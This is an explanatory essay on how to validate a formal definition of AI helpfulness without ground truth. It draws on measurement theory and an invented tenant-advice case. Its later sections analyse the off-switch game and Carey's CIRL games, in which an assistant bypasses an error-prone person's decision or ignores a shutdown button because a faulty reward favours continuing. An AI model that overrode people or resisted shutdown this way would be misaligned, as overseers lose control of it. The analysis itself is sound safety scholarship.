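# How to validate a formal definition of helpfulness when there is no ground truth

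## Why a definition of helpfulness cannot be checked against a right answer

To train an AI assistant to be helpful, developers need a more exact target than the ordinary word "helpful". They may use an equation, a set of written rules, or a second AI model that scores the assistant's replies. Each of these is a formal definition of helpfulness, and validating one means finding out whether a system that does well by that definition actually helps people.

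Some AI systems are easy to check against right answers. To test a speech recogniser, a developer can pay someone to type out a recording, then count the words the recogniser got wrong. The transcript is the ground truth, a set of right answers that exists apart from the system under test. Nobody has such a set for helpfulness, because people disagree about what would help, they change their minds as they learn more, and advice can help or harm them months after anyone stopped tracking its effects. Psychologists who measure anxiety or intelligence face the same difficulty, as do employers who assess how well their staff do their jobs. Most methods for testing a definition of helpfulness come from work on these problems.

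### From a tenant's wishes to a number

In an invented case, a housing charity runs an AI assistant that advises tenants. A tenant writes that the landlord wants to raise the rent by 18 percent next month, and asks for a polite letter accepting the increase. The tenant's city requires landlords to give three months' notice. The assistant could write the letter, or it could explain the notice rule and then offer to write it.

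The charity has a written definition of a helpful reply: "it advances what the tenant would want if well informed". Its staff cannot apply that sentence by hand to every reply the assistant produces in training. Instead they compare a few thousand pairs of replies, and the developer uses their choices to train a reward model, a model that scores replies and stands in for human judgment. The reward model gives the reply that explains the notice rule a score of 2.1. (That number is invented, like every other figure about the charity.)

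The score of 2.1 measures what the tenant wants only indirectly, because the definition stands in for what the tenant wants and the reward model stands in for the definition. The definition may be wrong, because this tenant asked for a letter and does not want a charity to act on what a better-informed version of them would want. Alternatively, the definition may be fine and the reward model wrong, because staff who were tired by mid-afternoon picked the longer reply whenever both looked competent. The score would be the same in both cases, so we could not use it to tell which error had occurred.

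### Three kinds of formal definition

A mathematical objective is the most exact kind. For the tenant it might read

$$y^* = \arg\max_y \; \mathbb{E}\left[V(o) \mid x, y\right],$$

where $x$ is the tenant's message, $y$ a possible reply, $o$ the way things turn out, and $V$ a number that ranks outcomes as the tenant would rank them if well informed. The assistant should pick the reply with the highest expected $V$. Mathematicians can prove things about such a formula, but writing down the letter $V$ does not supply its values.

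Written standards are looser and cover more. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's "formal framework for model behavior". Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* is the final authority on the company's vision for its Claude models. Anthropic aims to keep all its other guidance and training consistent with the document, but says Claude's behaviour might not always live up to it. A developer can use such a standard to catch an assistant that departs from the company's intentions, but the document's authority cannot establish whether those intentions amount to helping people.

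Then there is the learned scoring function, the charity's reward model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out the usual way to fit one, the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose each reply $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i$ greater than zero. The probability that a judge prefers reply $i$ to reply $j$ is then

$$P(i > j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

Writing each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$ lets the score $r_i$ take any value, positive or negative, and gives

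$$P(i > j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

If the reply that explains the notice rule scores 2.1 and the plain letter scores 1.0, the difference is 1.1 and $\sigma(1.1)$ is about 0.75. The reward model predicts that staff will choose the explanation three times in four. To train it, the developer takes a language model, adds a small layer that puts out a single number, and adjusts the whole to make the loss

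$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

as small as possible on average. For this pair the loss is 0.29 if the staff member chose the explanation and 1.39 if they chose the letter.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 50 to every score changes none of the predictions. This means we can't tell from a score of 2.1 alone whether a reply helped. Two replies that would both lead to the tenant losing the flat can still have scores 1.1 apart.

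*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) notes that preference labels also record which reply people preferred but not why, so a reward model can pick up bad tendencies in the judgments without anyone seeing where they came from. If one staff member chooses a reply for its accuracy and another chooses one for its length, the data records both choices in the same way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists further limits: the model cannot represent ties, it assumes that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, which is not always true of real people, and it reduces every quality of a reply to one number. Most important for validation, the loss does not include the tenant's informed wishes, so a low loss means only that the reward model predicts what the charity's staff will choose.

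### Why a proof does not close the gap

Formal verification, which engineers use to show that a system does what its designers specified, is one candidate for checking a definition of helpfulness. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) separates verification ("Did I build the system right?") from validity ("Did I build the right system?"). A verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions $\phi$, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements $\psi$". Programmers have proved such theorems about real software, including an entire operating-system kernel.

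Such a theorem can hold while the system does harm. The assumption $\phi$ may be false. For example, the charity might prove that its assistant always quotes the notice period in its legal database, but the city might change the law the next day. The requirement $\psi$ may also be the wrong one. Russell and colleagues borrow an example from a standard AI textbook, in which a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible dumps out its container and cleans up the same dirt again and again. The requirement should have been about how clean the floor is.

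Russell and colleagues say the designers cannot prove that $\psi$ is the right requirement, because nobody has made "beneficial" and "desirable" formal in their own right. A proof would have to connect $\psi$ to a formal statement of what is beneficial, and no such statement exists. If someone wrote one, $B$, a theorem prover could check that $\psi$ implies $B$, but the charity would still need some reason to believe $B$, and a better theorem prover could not provide it.

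People can still criticise a specification by looking at what follows from it, even though they have no finished standard to compare it with. Anyone who hears about the vacuum cleaner, for example, can tell without a formal theory of cleanliness that the requirement was wrong.

### Criterion, reliability, construct, validity

Four terms from the study of measurement make the problem easier to state.

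A criterion is a measure that people treat as the standard for checking another measure. When police forces check a roadside breath test against a blood test, the blood test is the criterion. The charity has candidates, such as whether the tenant still has the flat a year later, but each one leaves out part of what matters and is affected by things that don't. The charity also can't use a better-funded organisation's reward model as its standard. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, points out that reward models score the quality of text, just as the metrics researchers use to evaluate finished systems do. A good metric has a clear, standard definition that applies across organisations, but a reward model also has to reflect its owner's policies, such as which requests to refuse. Gehrmann concludes that such reward models are not comparable with one another.

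Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that repeats when someone repeats the measurement. If a staff member rates the same hundred replies twice, a week apart, a reliability of 0.8 means that four fifths of the variation repeats and the rest is noise. A measure can be highly reliable and still be wrong every time, like a bathroom scale that always adds three kilos.

Helpfulness, as the charity defines it, is a construct, meaning an attribute that people cannot observe directly and instead infer from several kinds of evidence. *Measurement in Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of English comprehension, which examiners infer from answers to a list of questions.

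Validity is how well the evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of what it is meant to measure. For example, a mathematics exam written in dense English is partly a reading test for children who are new to the language, so it would be a mistake to treat their marks as a measure of mathematical ability alone. When there is a good criterion, meaning a trusted separate measure of the same thing, researchers can check validity mostly by comparing the two sets of scores. Without one, they have to build an argument from many kinds of evidence. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the theory for doing this in 1955.

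How much validity requires is disputed. The psychologist Denny Borsboom, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, holds that a test is valid only if the attribute it measures exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the scores. This condition is hard for the charity to meet because most tenants never become well informed, and there may be no definite answer to what a tenant would want if well informed until someone informs them.

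Whether the score measures the construct is a separate question from whether the construct is the right thing to want. The charity could have a reward model that tracks informed wishes almost perfectly and still be wrong to put informed wishes ahead of stated ones. It could also have an excellent definition but a reward model that measures length. The charity can't tell which problem it has just from tenants' complaints about high-scoring replies. New data can repair a reward model, but a bad definition calls for an argument about what the charity owes tenants.

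### How temperature got a scale without a true thermometer

Scientists have learned to measure things without a prior standard before, and the best-studied case is temperature. The philosopher of science Hasok Chang describes this history in a 2004 book, and *Inventing Temperature*, NYU lecture notes on the book, reproduces its main arguments and tables.

Early thermometer makers marked 0 at the freezing point of water and 100 at its boiling point, then divided the space between into equal steps. Thermometers with different liquids disagreed everywhere between those points. When mercury read 50, alcohol read 44 and water read 26. To decide which liquid was right, the makers had to know how each expands with temperature, but they needed a thermometer they could trust to find that out. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement. We infer a quantity X from something observable, Y, using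 a law that connects them, but testing that law would require independent values of X, which we don't have. The charity has the same problem when it infers helpfulness (X) from its staff's choices (Y).

Jean-André De Luc tried to get round the problem in 1772 by mixing measured amounts of freezing and boiling water and calculating what the temperature of the mixture should be. Mercury thermometers came closest to the calculated values. But the calculation assumed that each further degree takes the same amount of heat. Nobody could yet test that assumption, and people with other theories of heat rejected it. John Dalton's theory implied that the true temperatures were higher than De Luc's figures, and René-Just Haüy's implied that they were lower.

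In work published in 1847, Henri Victor Regnault used a weaker requirement: if a type of thermometer gives true temperatures, all thermometers of that type must at least agree with each other. He called this comparability, and mercury thermometers failed the test. All the instruments below agreed at 100 degrees, but above that their readings varied with the kind of glass.

| Air thermometer (°C) | Mercury in crystal (°C) | Mercury in ordinary glass (°C) |
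|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| 150 | 150.40 | 149.80 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 |

Air thermometers passed Regnault's test. He filled two of them to quite different densities, and their readings never differed by more than 0.3 degrees up to about 340 degrees. The test required no theory of heat, only what Chang calls the principle of single value, that a real physical property has no more than one definite value in a given situation. Regnault did use a mercury thermometer inside the apparatus to correct for a little air in the connecting tubes, but Chang argues that this was acceptable because there was too little air for mercury's faults to matter much.

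The result fell short of proof. According to NYU's notes, several types of thermometer might each have passed the test and disagreed with one another, or none might have passed. Granados Mateo, in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, stresses that one could always think of another thing to vary, so at some point Regnault had to judge that the agreement was good enough to proceed. William Thomson later defined temperature using thermodynamics, and *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer* reports that experiments by Thomson and James Joule confirmed that Regnault's air thermometers agreed with this definition in practice. Chang calls the whole process epistemic iteration, in which people start from a standard they know to be imperfect, use it to learn something, and then use what they learned to correct the standard.

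Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, draw on the same history and recommend the same habit to people who evaluate AI. The charity could copy Regnault by training five reward models from the one definition, with different staff and different underlying language models, and checking whether they rank the same replies in the same order. If they do not, at most one of them is measuring what the definition describes. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because the models could agree by sharing a bias, such as favouring longer replies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about measuring instruments in general.

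The analogy with temperature has other limits. Regnault could assume that a flask of hot air has a single temperature, but it is much less clear that a reply has a single degree of helpfulness. The philosophers Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt argue that some concepts, such as poverty, have too many aspects to be measured on one scale without losing information, and helpfulness seems to be another. If so, two methods may disagree because they measure different aspects of helpfulness, and a developer who treats the disagreement as instrument error will discard information. Thermodynamics also eventually gave temperature a theoretical basis, whereas nobody has a theory that seems likely to do the same for helpfulness.

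The most serious doubt concerns values. In *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, Tal (2013) doubts that rounds of mutual correction can settle whether questionnaires about well-being and quality of life measure what they should. These questionnaires are much closer to the charity's problem than any thermometer is. Drawing on the philosopher Anna Alexandrova, Tal argues that their validity depends on ethical considerations as much as on stability, and that these considerations change with the context. Uniform answers are not always desirable. A tenant facing eviction and a tenant with a leaking tap may mean different things by help, and the charity could make its scores more consistent by ignoring the difference.

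## Writing down what helpfulness means and what should follow from it

The charity defines a helpful reply as one that "advances what the tenant would want if well informed". As it stands, no score could count against this definition, because whether the reward model scores the polite letter or the explanation of the notice rule higher, a defender can say that a well-informed tenant would have wanted that reply. So the charity first has to write down which results would show that something is wrong.

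### How a construct gets its meaning

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) addresses the same problem in personality testing. Psychologists had no criterion for a trait such as anxiety that everyone trusted, and they could search forever for a better standard against which to check each imperfect one.

Cronbach and Meehl argue that a construct gets its meaning from the laws in which it occurs. They call the whole set of laws a nomological network. The laws, which can be statistical, link constructs to each other, constructs to observable things, or observable things to each other. At least some of them have to involve observations, because otherwise nothing could contradict the network.

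They illustrate this with an imaginary test, X. Its scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that two quantities show no tendency to rise and fall together.) This could mean that X measures proneness to anxiety or that it measures academic ambition. In further studies, X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. Patients with an anxiety diagnosis score higher than patients with depression, who score higher than people with no diagnosis. X has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. Together, these observations are hard to explain unless X measures anxiety, even though none of them is the criterion for it.

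Psychologists, like the makers of thermometers, have used a new measure to correct the standard they started from. They first valued Alfred Binet's intelligence scale because its scores tended to agree with teachers' judgments of children. By 1955, if three teachers called a child with an IQ of 135 stupid, psychologists would ask what had distorted the teachers' judgment or held back the child's schoolwork. The charity likewise has to start from its staff's choices, but a good enough network could give it grounds to say that the staff chose wrongly.

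### Five accounts of help for one tenant

People can validate a measure together only if they accept roughly the same network. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, one researcher uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault on others, while another includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness may convince the first that it does not.

"Helpful" has at least five readings, and they favour different replies to the tenant whose landlord wants 18 percent more rent next month.

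| Account of help | The tenant asks for a letter accepting the increase | The tenant adds that they know about the three months' notice and want to accept anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Doing what the tenant asked | Write the letter | Write the letter |
| Satisfying present preferences | Write the letter | Write the letter |
| Satisfying informed preferences | Explain the notice rule, then offer the letter | Write the letter |
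| Serving the tenant's welfare | Explain the rule and advise against paying early | Advise against paying early if the tenant can't easily afford it |
| Meeting the norms of an adviser's role | Explain the rule and leave the decision to the tenant | Check that the tenant has understood the rule, then write the letter |

Doing what the tenant asked and satisfying present preferences favour the same reply in both cases. They favour different replies when the tenant makes a slip, for example by asking for a letter that accepts "18 percent" when the figures in the message come to 28. Informed preferences and role norms also sometimes conflict. A tenant who fully understands the situation may still want the assistant to overstate their income to a new landlord, which a housing adviser's professional code would forbid.

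Defining helpfulness as following instructions makes it easy to check and leaves the tenant in charge, but it fails tenants who don't know what to ask for. Present preferences are easy to collect as ratings, although a tenant who has never heard of the notice rule may rate the letter highly. Informed preferences avoid that problem, but they depend on what someone would want in a situation that may never arise. Welfare has observable signs, such as whether the tenant falls into arrears, but it can justify overriding a competent adult.

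Experienced advisers can check a reply against role norms, but a professional code may protect the adviser more than the client. Anthropic has a similar worry about rigid rules, that a model trained to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this isn't in the person's interest, might learn to care more about covering itself than about meeting the person's needs.

### What developers have written down

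Researchers often skip this choice. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) coded 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most do not define values. The papers rely heavily on "preferences" instead. Ahmed and colleagues warn that this can reduce complex, culturally specific ideas to choices between two options. Relying on preferences also tends to favour present ones, since a label records what someone picked at the time.

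Definitions of helpfulness vary by field, and Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found no standard one. Work on education describes a helpful model as one that finds the best learning strategies for each student, while an influential definition for general assistants requires only a clear attempt to do the task or answer the question. A model could meet the definition for general assistants by doing a student's homework.

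*How to specify an alignment target* (Juggins, 2025) divides defining a target into three steps: a high-level idea, a detailed specification that other people can criticise, and an encoding that a training process can use. In an early project, Anthropic skipped the second step. It asked crowd workers to rate replies for helpfulness and harmlessness without a detailed specification of either, and trained on the results, so there was no separate definition to check the ratings against.

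Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 is much more detailed. It distinguishes helpfulness from "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user" and says Claude should care about people's "deep interests and intentions". Claude should consider what users immediately want, their final goals, their unstated standards, their right to decide for themselves and their long-term wellbeing. This list draws on several of the accounts in the table. The constitution leaves most of the balancing to Claude's judgment, but it settles some conflicts. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to do what the user wants. By analogy, Claude should tell the tenant about the notice rule and still write the letter if the tenant wants it. The constitution comes closest to the charity's definition when it accepts only the kinds of reliance on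 Claude that a person "would endorse on reflection".

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment in cases their instructions don't cover. The foundation of the new version is faithfulness to human intent, which the company describes as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them" (quoted in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Another of the five values, human agency, means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Both values seem to favour explaining the notice rule and leaving the decision to the tenant. The version that OpenAI (2025) published a year earlier relied on role norms, comparing the assistant to a "conscientious employee"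 who may push back when a request goes against the user's best interests but respects the user's final decision.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, but complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and don't show what OpenAI wants in hard cases. Validation needs hard cases, because an example on which all five accounts agree cannot show which of them a reward model has learned. Developers also keep changing these documents. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list four updates to the Model Spec between September 2025 and August 2026, before the October revision. Anyone who derives predictions from the Model Spec should therefore record which version they used.

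### Six predictions for the housing assistant

The charity has chosen informed preferences. If its reward model measures them, the following should hold.

| What the charity compares | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Replies that mention a legal protection the tenant seems not to know about, against replies to the same message that leave it out | Positive: mentioning the protection raises the score |
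| The same two kinds of reply, when the tenant knows about the protection and has decided not to use it | Zero or negative: mentioning it no longer raises the score |
| Scores against tenants' own ratings, collected before and after an adviser explains their legal position | Positive, and stronger for the ratings collected afterwards |
| Replies that give a wrong notice period, against the same replies with the right one | Negative: the error lowers the score |
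| Scores against length, among replies that contain the same information | Zero |
| Replies with added praise for the tenant, against the same replies without it | Zero |

Comparing groups of replies follows a standard method. Cronbach and Meehl describe how Thurstone and Chave checked a scale of attitudes to the church by comparing church members with people who did not attend. The groups' scores had to differ but also overlap, since some members are lukewarm and some non-attenders are devout. Similarly, some plain letters should outscore some replies that cite the law, such as those citing a law that doesn't apply to the tenancy. If every reply with a legal paragraph outscored every reply without one, the reward model would probably have learned to detect legal paragraphs.

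The tenants' ratings take the longest to collect, because someone has to explain the law to each tenant, but they are the closest evidence of the informed wishes in the definition. They are still imperfect, since an adviser who is keen on tenants' rights could talk tenants into wanting a fight.

The prediction about length applies only to replies that contain the same information. Across all replies, length would probably correlate with the score for a good reason, since explaining the notice rule takes more words than leaving it out. Developers treat padding as a fault. When OpenAI updated one of its ChatGPT models in May 2026, it listed "fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses" among the improvements. As for praise, Anthropic's constitution lists flattery among the things people often see as corrosive. The charity should not extend the prediction about praise to all warmth, because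 a frightened tenant may well want reassurance.

A prediction of zero can also put a number on what is wrong with a measure. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test of creativity, defined as something independent of knowledge, that correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so at least

$$0.40^2 = 0.16,$$

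or 16 percent, of the reliable variation in the creativity scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that does require some creativity, then as a tentative estimate at least 36 percent of the variation is relevant. The true share would lie somewhere between 36 and 84 percent. The charity could apply the same arithmetic to length, though how much irrelevant variation it should tolerate depends on what it will use the scores for.

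Varied predictions test a definition better than several versions of the same prediction. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a scale built from the answers of hospital patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality. High scores also turned up among hunters who had carelessly shot someone, professional actors, and school pupils whose classmates thought them irresponsible. It is hard to think of a simple rival explanation that covers both the hunters and the actors. The charity would learn more from a set of predictions covering the notice rule, ratings, errors and style than from six predictions about the notice rule alone.

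### Whether any theory of helpfulness is strong enough

*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) argues that AI researchers should write down a network before they build a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). The paper's main example is reasoning, for which psychologists already have a well-supported theory, Cattell–Horn–Carroll. The theory groups narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence, under broad capabilities, such as reasoning, and predicts how those capabilities should correlate. For example, high reasoning scores should accompany high working memory scores. If a language model scores very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, as some studies suggest, then either the benchmarks or the theory needs to be re-examined.

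Nobody has a comparable theory of helpfulness, and even psychologists' theories may be too weak. Borsboom, whose causal view of validity is a rival to Cronbach and Meehl's, objects that networks can define few, if any, psychological terms unambiguously. Freiesleben replies that the networks in psychology are thin partly because it is hard to test the same people on many constructs, whereas researchers can easily run one language model through many more tasks. The charity can score thousands of altered replies in an afternoon, but informing tenants and asking what they want is as slow as any study in psychology. Even with more data, the charity would not know which correlations to expect.

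A better reply is that the charity can reject a bad measure without a complete theory of helpfulness. Cronbach and Meehl accept that psychologists' networks are vague and incomplete, which makes their constructs loose, but they think even a sketchy network gives a construct some meaning. The prediction about wrong notice periods follows almost directly from the words "well informed", so the charity can reject a reward model that gives higher scores to replies with the wrong period.

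However, the safest predictions do the least to distinguish the rival accounts. Almost any account of help implies that a wrong notice period is bad for the tenant. To distinguish informed preferences from welfare, the charity needs a case where the tenant knows the rule and wants to accept anyway, but people are more likely to dispute the right reply in that case. Several reward models might also pass and still disagree with one another, as with Regnault's test of thermometers.

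### When a prediction fails

Suppose the reward model scores plain letters above replies that explain the notice rule. Cronbach and Meehl describe three ways to read such a result. The reward model may not measure informed wishes. The theoretical network may be wrong, because tenants who learn about the notice period often prefer to keep the peace with their landlord. Or the study may have been a poor test, perhaps because the explanations were written in stiff legal English.

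The charity should first look for a specific fault in the study and, if it finds one, fix it and run the study again. If the study was sound, the charity has to compare the independent support for the reward model with the support for the network. It could explain the notice rule to 50 tenants and ask what they want to do. If 46 want to use the rule (an invented figure), the assumption behind the prediction is solid and the reward model is probably at fault. If only 24 do, the assumption was too broad. A long record of success on varied predictions would count in the reward model's favour. If neither the reward model nor the network has much support, the failure shows only that the charity can't rely on the link between them, and the charity has to decide which one to work on.

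Freiesleben would usually doubt an AI benchmark before doubting the theory, because researchers have only begun to develop rigorous ways to validate benchmarks. Reward models are open to doubt for the same reason, but the charity's assumptions about tenants may be just as untested.

If the charity changes the network, it changes what it means by "helpful". It might decide that mentioning the notice rule should raise the score only when the tenant would struggle to pay the increase. Cronbach and Meehl require any such revision to be tested on new data, because the investigator has shaped the new prediction to fit the old results. Without this requirement, the charity could explain away any failed prediction by adding another exception to its definition.

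They also hold users of a measure to a stricter standard than its developers. A developer may bet that the theory is wrong and continue the research, but a user should not base final decisions on a measure until its predictions have held up. The charity is both developer and user, so it can keep investigating a reward model that has failed a sound test, but it should not use that model to train the assistant in the meantime.

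## Testing a definition by working out what it would recommend

The charity can find fault with a definition of helpfulness before it collects any data, as with the robot vacuum cleaner. Its staff imagine a machine that satisfies the definition perfectly, work out what it would do in a particular case, and ask whether anyone would accept the result. Cederborg and Chi (2024), in *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)*, recommend this exercise for alignment targets, which are statements of what an AI system should aim for. They are concerned with powerful autonomous systems that nobody could safely try out first, but the method also suits a housing assistant because it takes only a few hours of thought.

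Researchers have examined two well-known formal definitions of helping in this way and found serious faults in both.

### Helping as a game with a hidden goal

The first definition is the assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed as a formal account of what it means to align a machine with a person's values. A human and a robot act in the same world, and one reward function scores them both:

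$$R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta).$$

Here $s$ is the state of the world, $a^H$ and $a^R$ are the two players' actions, and $\theta$ is a parameter describing what the human cares about. At the start, chance draws the first state and $\theta$ from a probability distribution $P_0$, called the prior. Both players know $P_0$, but only the human sees $\theta$. At each step they observe the state, act, see each other's action and collect the same reward. The best pair of strategies maximises

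$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right],$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The robot starts with the prior as its belief $b$ about $\theta$ and revises it after each human action by Bayes' rule:

$$b_{\text{new}}(\theta) \propto \pi^H(a^H \mid s, \theta)\; b(\theta).$$

The term $\pi^H$ is the probability that a human with goal $\theta$ would take that action. For the tenant, $\theta$ might be the weight they put on money compared with a quiet relationship with the landlord. The assistant would treat the request for a letter as evidence about that weight.

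People act differently when teaching than when working alone, and the game allows for this. In one example from the paper, a human makes two items, and then a robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.52 (an invented value) and the robot starts out treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A human working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that expects this would learn only that $\theta$ is above 0.5, estimate it at 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the human makes one of each instead, worth 1, the robot infers that $\theta$ is about 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.04 in the first round to gain 3.2 in the second.

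Under this definition, a good assistant learns from what people choose to show it and has reason to ask questions. Most people would accept both consequences.

### When the assistant should ask first

In a second paper, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, derived a consequence about deference. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide. Let $U$ be the action's value to the human, which the robot does not know, and let switching off be worth 0. A rational human allows the action only when $U$ is not negative, so the robot's gain from asking, compared with the better of its other two options, is

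$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0).$$

The gain from asking first is never negative. Suppose the assistant could email the acceptance letter to the landlord, and estimates a 70 percent chance that sending it is worth 10 to the tenant and a 30 percent chance that it is worth −20 (invented figures). Sending it at once has an expected value of $0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 20 = 1$. Asking first has an expected value of $0.7 \times 10 = 7$, because the tenant would stop a harmful letter. The assistant therefore asks first, although nobody wrote a rule requiring it.

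The incentive shrinks when people make mistakes. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch. If the tenant decides wrongly a fraction $e$ of the time, whether or not the letter is a good idea, asking is worth $7 - 13e$. This is better than sending the letter at once as long as $e$ is below about 46 percent. But if the assistant is 95 percent sure that the letter is a good idea, sending it is worth 8.5 and asking is worth $9.5 - 10.5e$, so the assistant would bypass any tenant who errs more than about one time in ten.

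The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records a debate among researchers over whether it is a feature or a bug that such a system may ignore a shutdown command from a human who is likely to choose badly. It looks like a feature with the toddler, but many housing advisers would call it a bug with an adult whose name is on the letter, however often the tenant is wrong. The charity would want to know about this behaviour before adopting the definition, and it can find out with a few lines of arithmetic.

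### When the prior is wrong

These results also require the robot's beliefs about $\theta$ to be sound, which depends on the prior. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so a goal that starts with probability zero stays at zero whatever the human does. If the developers never considered tenants who would pay extra to stay on good terms with a landlord, the assistant will interpret every such request as evidence of some other goal or as a mistake. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) follows earlier work in assuming that both players have the correct prior.

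Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, used small games to show what an error can cost. In one of them, $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A safe action is worth 1 and a risky action is worth $2 - 52\theta$, so the risky one pays 2 or loses 50. The human knows $\theta$ and advises the AI. In nine cases out of ten the AI has the right formula, but in the tenth a programmer has made a sign error and the AI computes $2 + 52\theta$. The risky action then looks better for either value of $\theta$, so the AI ignores the advice. Even if everything else goes perfectly, the average result is

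$$0.5 \times 2 + 0.45 \times 1 - 0.05 \times 50 = -1.05.$$

A shutdown button does not help if the AI can choose whether to obey it, because the faulty AI computes a higher reward for continuing. Hard-wiring the AI to obey raises the achievable average to 0.9, but the losses return if the AI can avoid the situations in which the button works. Carey notes that a wrong prior would cause the same problem if the games were changed trivially.

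Carey's remedy is a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even when the rest of the system contains errors. The module would make the system safer but would not make the definition more valid. This definition works only if someone supplies a correct probability distribution over what tenants want, but the charity turned to a formal definition because it had no ground truth about that.

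### Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from mistakes

The other input to Bayes' rule, $\pi^H$, describes how a person's goals lead to their actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that developers cannot learn it from behaviour alone.

They describe a person as a pair made up of a reward function $R$, which represents the person's goals, and a planner $p$, which turns goals into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, ignorance and bias. An observer sees only the behaviour, $\pi = p(R)$. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour, because $p$ can be a planner that produces $\pi$ whatever the goals are. All the following readings fit a tenant who asks for a letter accepting the rent increase.

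| Supposed goal | Supposed way of choosing | What helping would mean |
|---|---|---|
| To accept the increase | Always picks the best action for the goal | Write the letter |
| To avoid accepting it | Always picks the worst action for the goal | Do the opposite of what the tenant asks |
| None | Acts this way whatever the goal | Nothing in particular |
| To pay no more than the law requires | Chooses sensibly but doesn't know the notice rule | Explain the rule |

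More observations would not help, since Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one, so Armstrong and Mindermann also compare the readings by simplicity, measured as the length of the shortest computer program that describes each pair of planner and goals. The first three readings are among the simplest. Reversing both the planner and the goals of any sensible reading gives a pair that is about as complex but has exactly the opposite goals. The argument depends on using a reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible reading is more complex than the first three, because it would have to describe so many human biases.

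People still work out what others want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they did not get from observation alone. These are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake. The charity makes such an assumption when it treats the tenant's ignorance of the notice rule as a reason to discount the request.

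Economists who infer preferences from choices face a similar problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability of each choice, $\log \pi(a \mid s)$, fits any observed behaviour perfectly. It suggests that experiments in different environments may narrow down the possible rewards. This can work if the researcher already knows how people turn goals into choices, but Armstrong and Mindermann's result covers the case where the researcher doesn't. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still learning. If an observer assumes only that the learner's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero, the observer can identify the learner's favourite action in each situation but can't, in general, tell how they rank the rest. Stronger guarantees need a stronger assumption,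 such as that the learner's probability of choosing an action rises exponentially with how good the action is.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting behaviour on tasks where the goal is known. The charity could give volunteers a written goal, such as "keep the flat and spend as little as possible", and record the mistakes they make. Those records would be evidence about $\pi^H$, but the charity would still have to assume that tenants make the same mistakes when their own homes are at stake.

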